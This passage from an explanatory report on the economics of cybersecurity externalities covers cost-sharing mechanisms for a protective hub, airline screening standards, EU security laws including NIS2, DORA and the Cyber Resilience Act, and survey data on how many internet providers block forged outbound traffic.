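| One firm refuses to join | 330 if it is the hub | 11.1 if it is another firm | varies |

In the Externality mechanism, each party proposes how much everyone should invest and what prices they should pay. The plan is the average of the proposed investments. Each party pays a price set by other parties' proposals, plus a penalty if its investment proposal differs from the next party's. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the best plan and the payments add up to zero. Here, each of the nine firms pays the hub 46. All ten firms are better off than without the mechanism, but any of the nine could cut its cost from 56 to 11.1 by leaving it.

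In the Pivotal mechanism, a party receives whatever its participation saves the others, or pays whatever it costs them. The hub saves the other nine firms 810 and receives that full amount, while each of the others pays about 0.5. No firm wants to leave, but the organiser has to raise about 805 from outside the group.

The difficulty is that a firm benefits from the hub's protection even if it doesn't pay. If the hub could cut it off, the firm would pay 46 to stay connected, because protecting itself alone would bring its total cost to 330.

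The mechanisms can meet all three goals in some networks, such as when each firm's protection helps others more than itself and a firm that left would have to start investing again. In other simulations by Naghizadeh and Liu, the mechanisms came closer to meeting all three goals as firms became less dependent on each other, but there was also less to gain from using the mechanisms. Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledged that their 2013 paper avoided the problem by assuming that a government would require firms to join or that a separate reward would attract them.

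### Standards and membership rules

A government can require protection. In the airline model, this works if screening costs less than 280, but at a higher cost it leaves both airlines worse off. Unlike a tax based on harm, a uniform requirement doesn't let an airline with unusually high screening costs pay instead of screening. Someone also has to check that the airlines comply.

An association can enforce a standard by having its members refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't meet it. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, could tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen. When screening costs 150 and airline B already screens, airline A will screen too if it would otherwise lose more than 50 a trip in business from connecting passengers. Refusing A's bags also protects B, but B loses business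 too, and not every airline belonged to the association.

In the Brookings brief, Kunreuther and Heal favoured combining regulation with insurance and private inspections. Insurers would hire inspectors and offer lower premiums to firms that passed, while government inspectors concentrated on the rest. Trials with chemical plants in Delaware and Pennsylvania had encouraging results. Insurers have good reason to inspect strictly, but mainly for measures that reduce their own clients' losses, so the regulation has to specify the measures that mostly protect others.

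The EU now has three major laws that set security standards:

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | National laws were due in October 2024, but many countries were late |
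| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, with separate oversight of their most important technology suppliers | Test defences, report serious incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers | In application since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Build in security, fix flaws, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours | Reporting began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027 |

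Under NIS2, fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities consider the effects on others when they set a fine, but they can fine an organisation only for breaking the rules, so one that complies pays nothing for the risk it still passes on.

DORA has specific rules for hubs. In November 2025 European regulators designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations, and fine those that fail to cooperate with an investigation. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. Such an order resembles the airline association's refusal to accept bags, although it would be costly for a bank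 that had built its systems around one cloud.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies whose products pass risk on to others. Once its main obligations take effect, it would cover programs that customers install on their own servers, such as cPGuard. It largely exempts free open-source software that nobody develops commercially, so it does little to pay the volunteers who fix flaws in widely used programs.

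There is little evidence yet on whether these laws reduce losses. Because some countries adopted NIS2 late, researchers might be able to find out by comparing similar firms in early and late countries, much as Crosignani and colleagues did with customers of NotPetya's victims. By May 2025, the European Commission was still pursuing 19 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully adopted it. Counting reported incidents would be misleading, because a new duty to report can raise the number even if attacks become rarer.

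### Blocking forged internet traffic

Internet providers offer a rare chance to measure how many organisations adopt a protection that mainly helps others. Every packet of data carries a source address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send servers small requests that appear to come from a victim, and the servers then flood the victim with much larger replies. Outbound source address validation stops packets with forged addresses from leaving a provider's network. Engineers have recommended it since 2000, but the provider bears the cost, and the victims are usually on other networks.

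Few of the tested networks consistently block forged outgoing traffic. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from January 2026 for 2,648 networks using IPv4, the older and still common address system. Of these, 11.0 per cent blocked forged outgoing traffic in every test, 3.2 per cent in some tests and 85.8 per cent in none.

They also measured inbound validation, which protects the provider's own network. It was at least partly in place in 33.5 per cent of networks, compared with 14.2 per cent for outbound validation. This fits the idea that providers protect themselves before others. But the comparison is weak, because the two surveys covered different networks and only 3.9 per cent of networks had inbound validation in every test, a smaller share than for outbound validation.

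Older figures look much better. An Internet Society post (2013) estimated that about 25 per cent of networks let forged packets out, and Luckie, Beverly and colleagues put the figure at a quarter or more for the year to August 2019. Both used the Spoofer project, in which volunteers test their own networks from inside. The project's recent data still show only about 20 per cent of networks with no outbound validation.

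The gap probably exists mostly because the methods test different networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OSAVRoute*, argue that people who volunteer for the Spoofer test are more likely to care about forged traffic. Networks in MANRS, a voluntary scheme for safer internet routing, made up 23.9 per cent of the Spoofer sample and 4.3 per cent of theirs.

Their own method may err in the other direction and overstate the share of networks without outbound validation. It tests networks from outside by finding devices that forward packets without replacing the source address, often because someone set them up badly. Networks with such devices may be less careful in other ways too, so the true share could be well below 85 per cent. Neither sample represents the whole internet.

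Wang and colleagues also combined both kinds of data and reported that 45.2 per cent of MANRS members had at least some outbound validation, compared with 18.8 per cent of other networks, although the percentages in their chart add up to 43.2 for members. An earlier study found no such difference in 2019. Wang and colleagues credit the scheme's efforts for the change, but providers that already block forged traffic may be more likely to join. MANRS recommends outbound validation but does not require it.

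Even if membership caused the whole difference, it would have little effect on the internet. Only about 1.6 per cent of networks belong, so raising adoption among them by 26 percentage points would add about 0.4 points overall. A critical coalition is also unlikely to bring in the rest, because a provider gains almost nothing from blocking its own forged traffic, whatever the others do. It would need a lasting payment or penalty of roughly the full cost of blocking.

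Providers that want to block forged traffic can still fail. One national provider told researchers that it had installed validation everywhere between its city networks and its backbone, but they found that about 10 per cent of the addresses they tested could still send forged packets to other networks. For more than half of the affected blocks of addresses, the provider had wrongly assumed that its routers rejected any traffic it hadn't explicitly allowed. Outside tests like these could help enforce a standard, but they have so far reached only about 4 per cent of the internet's networks.
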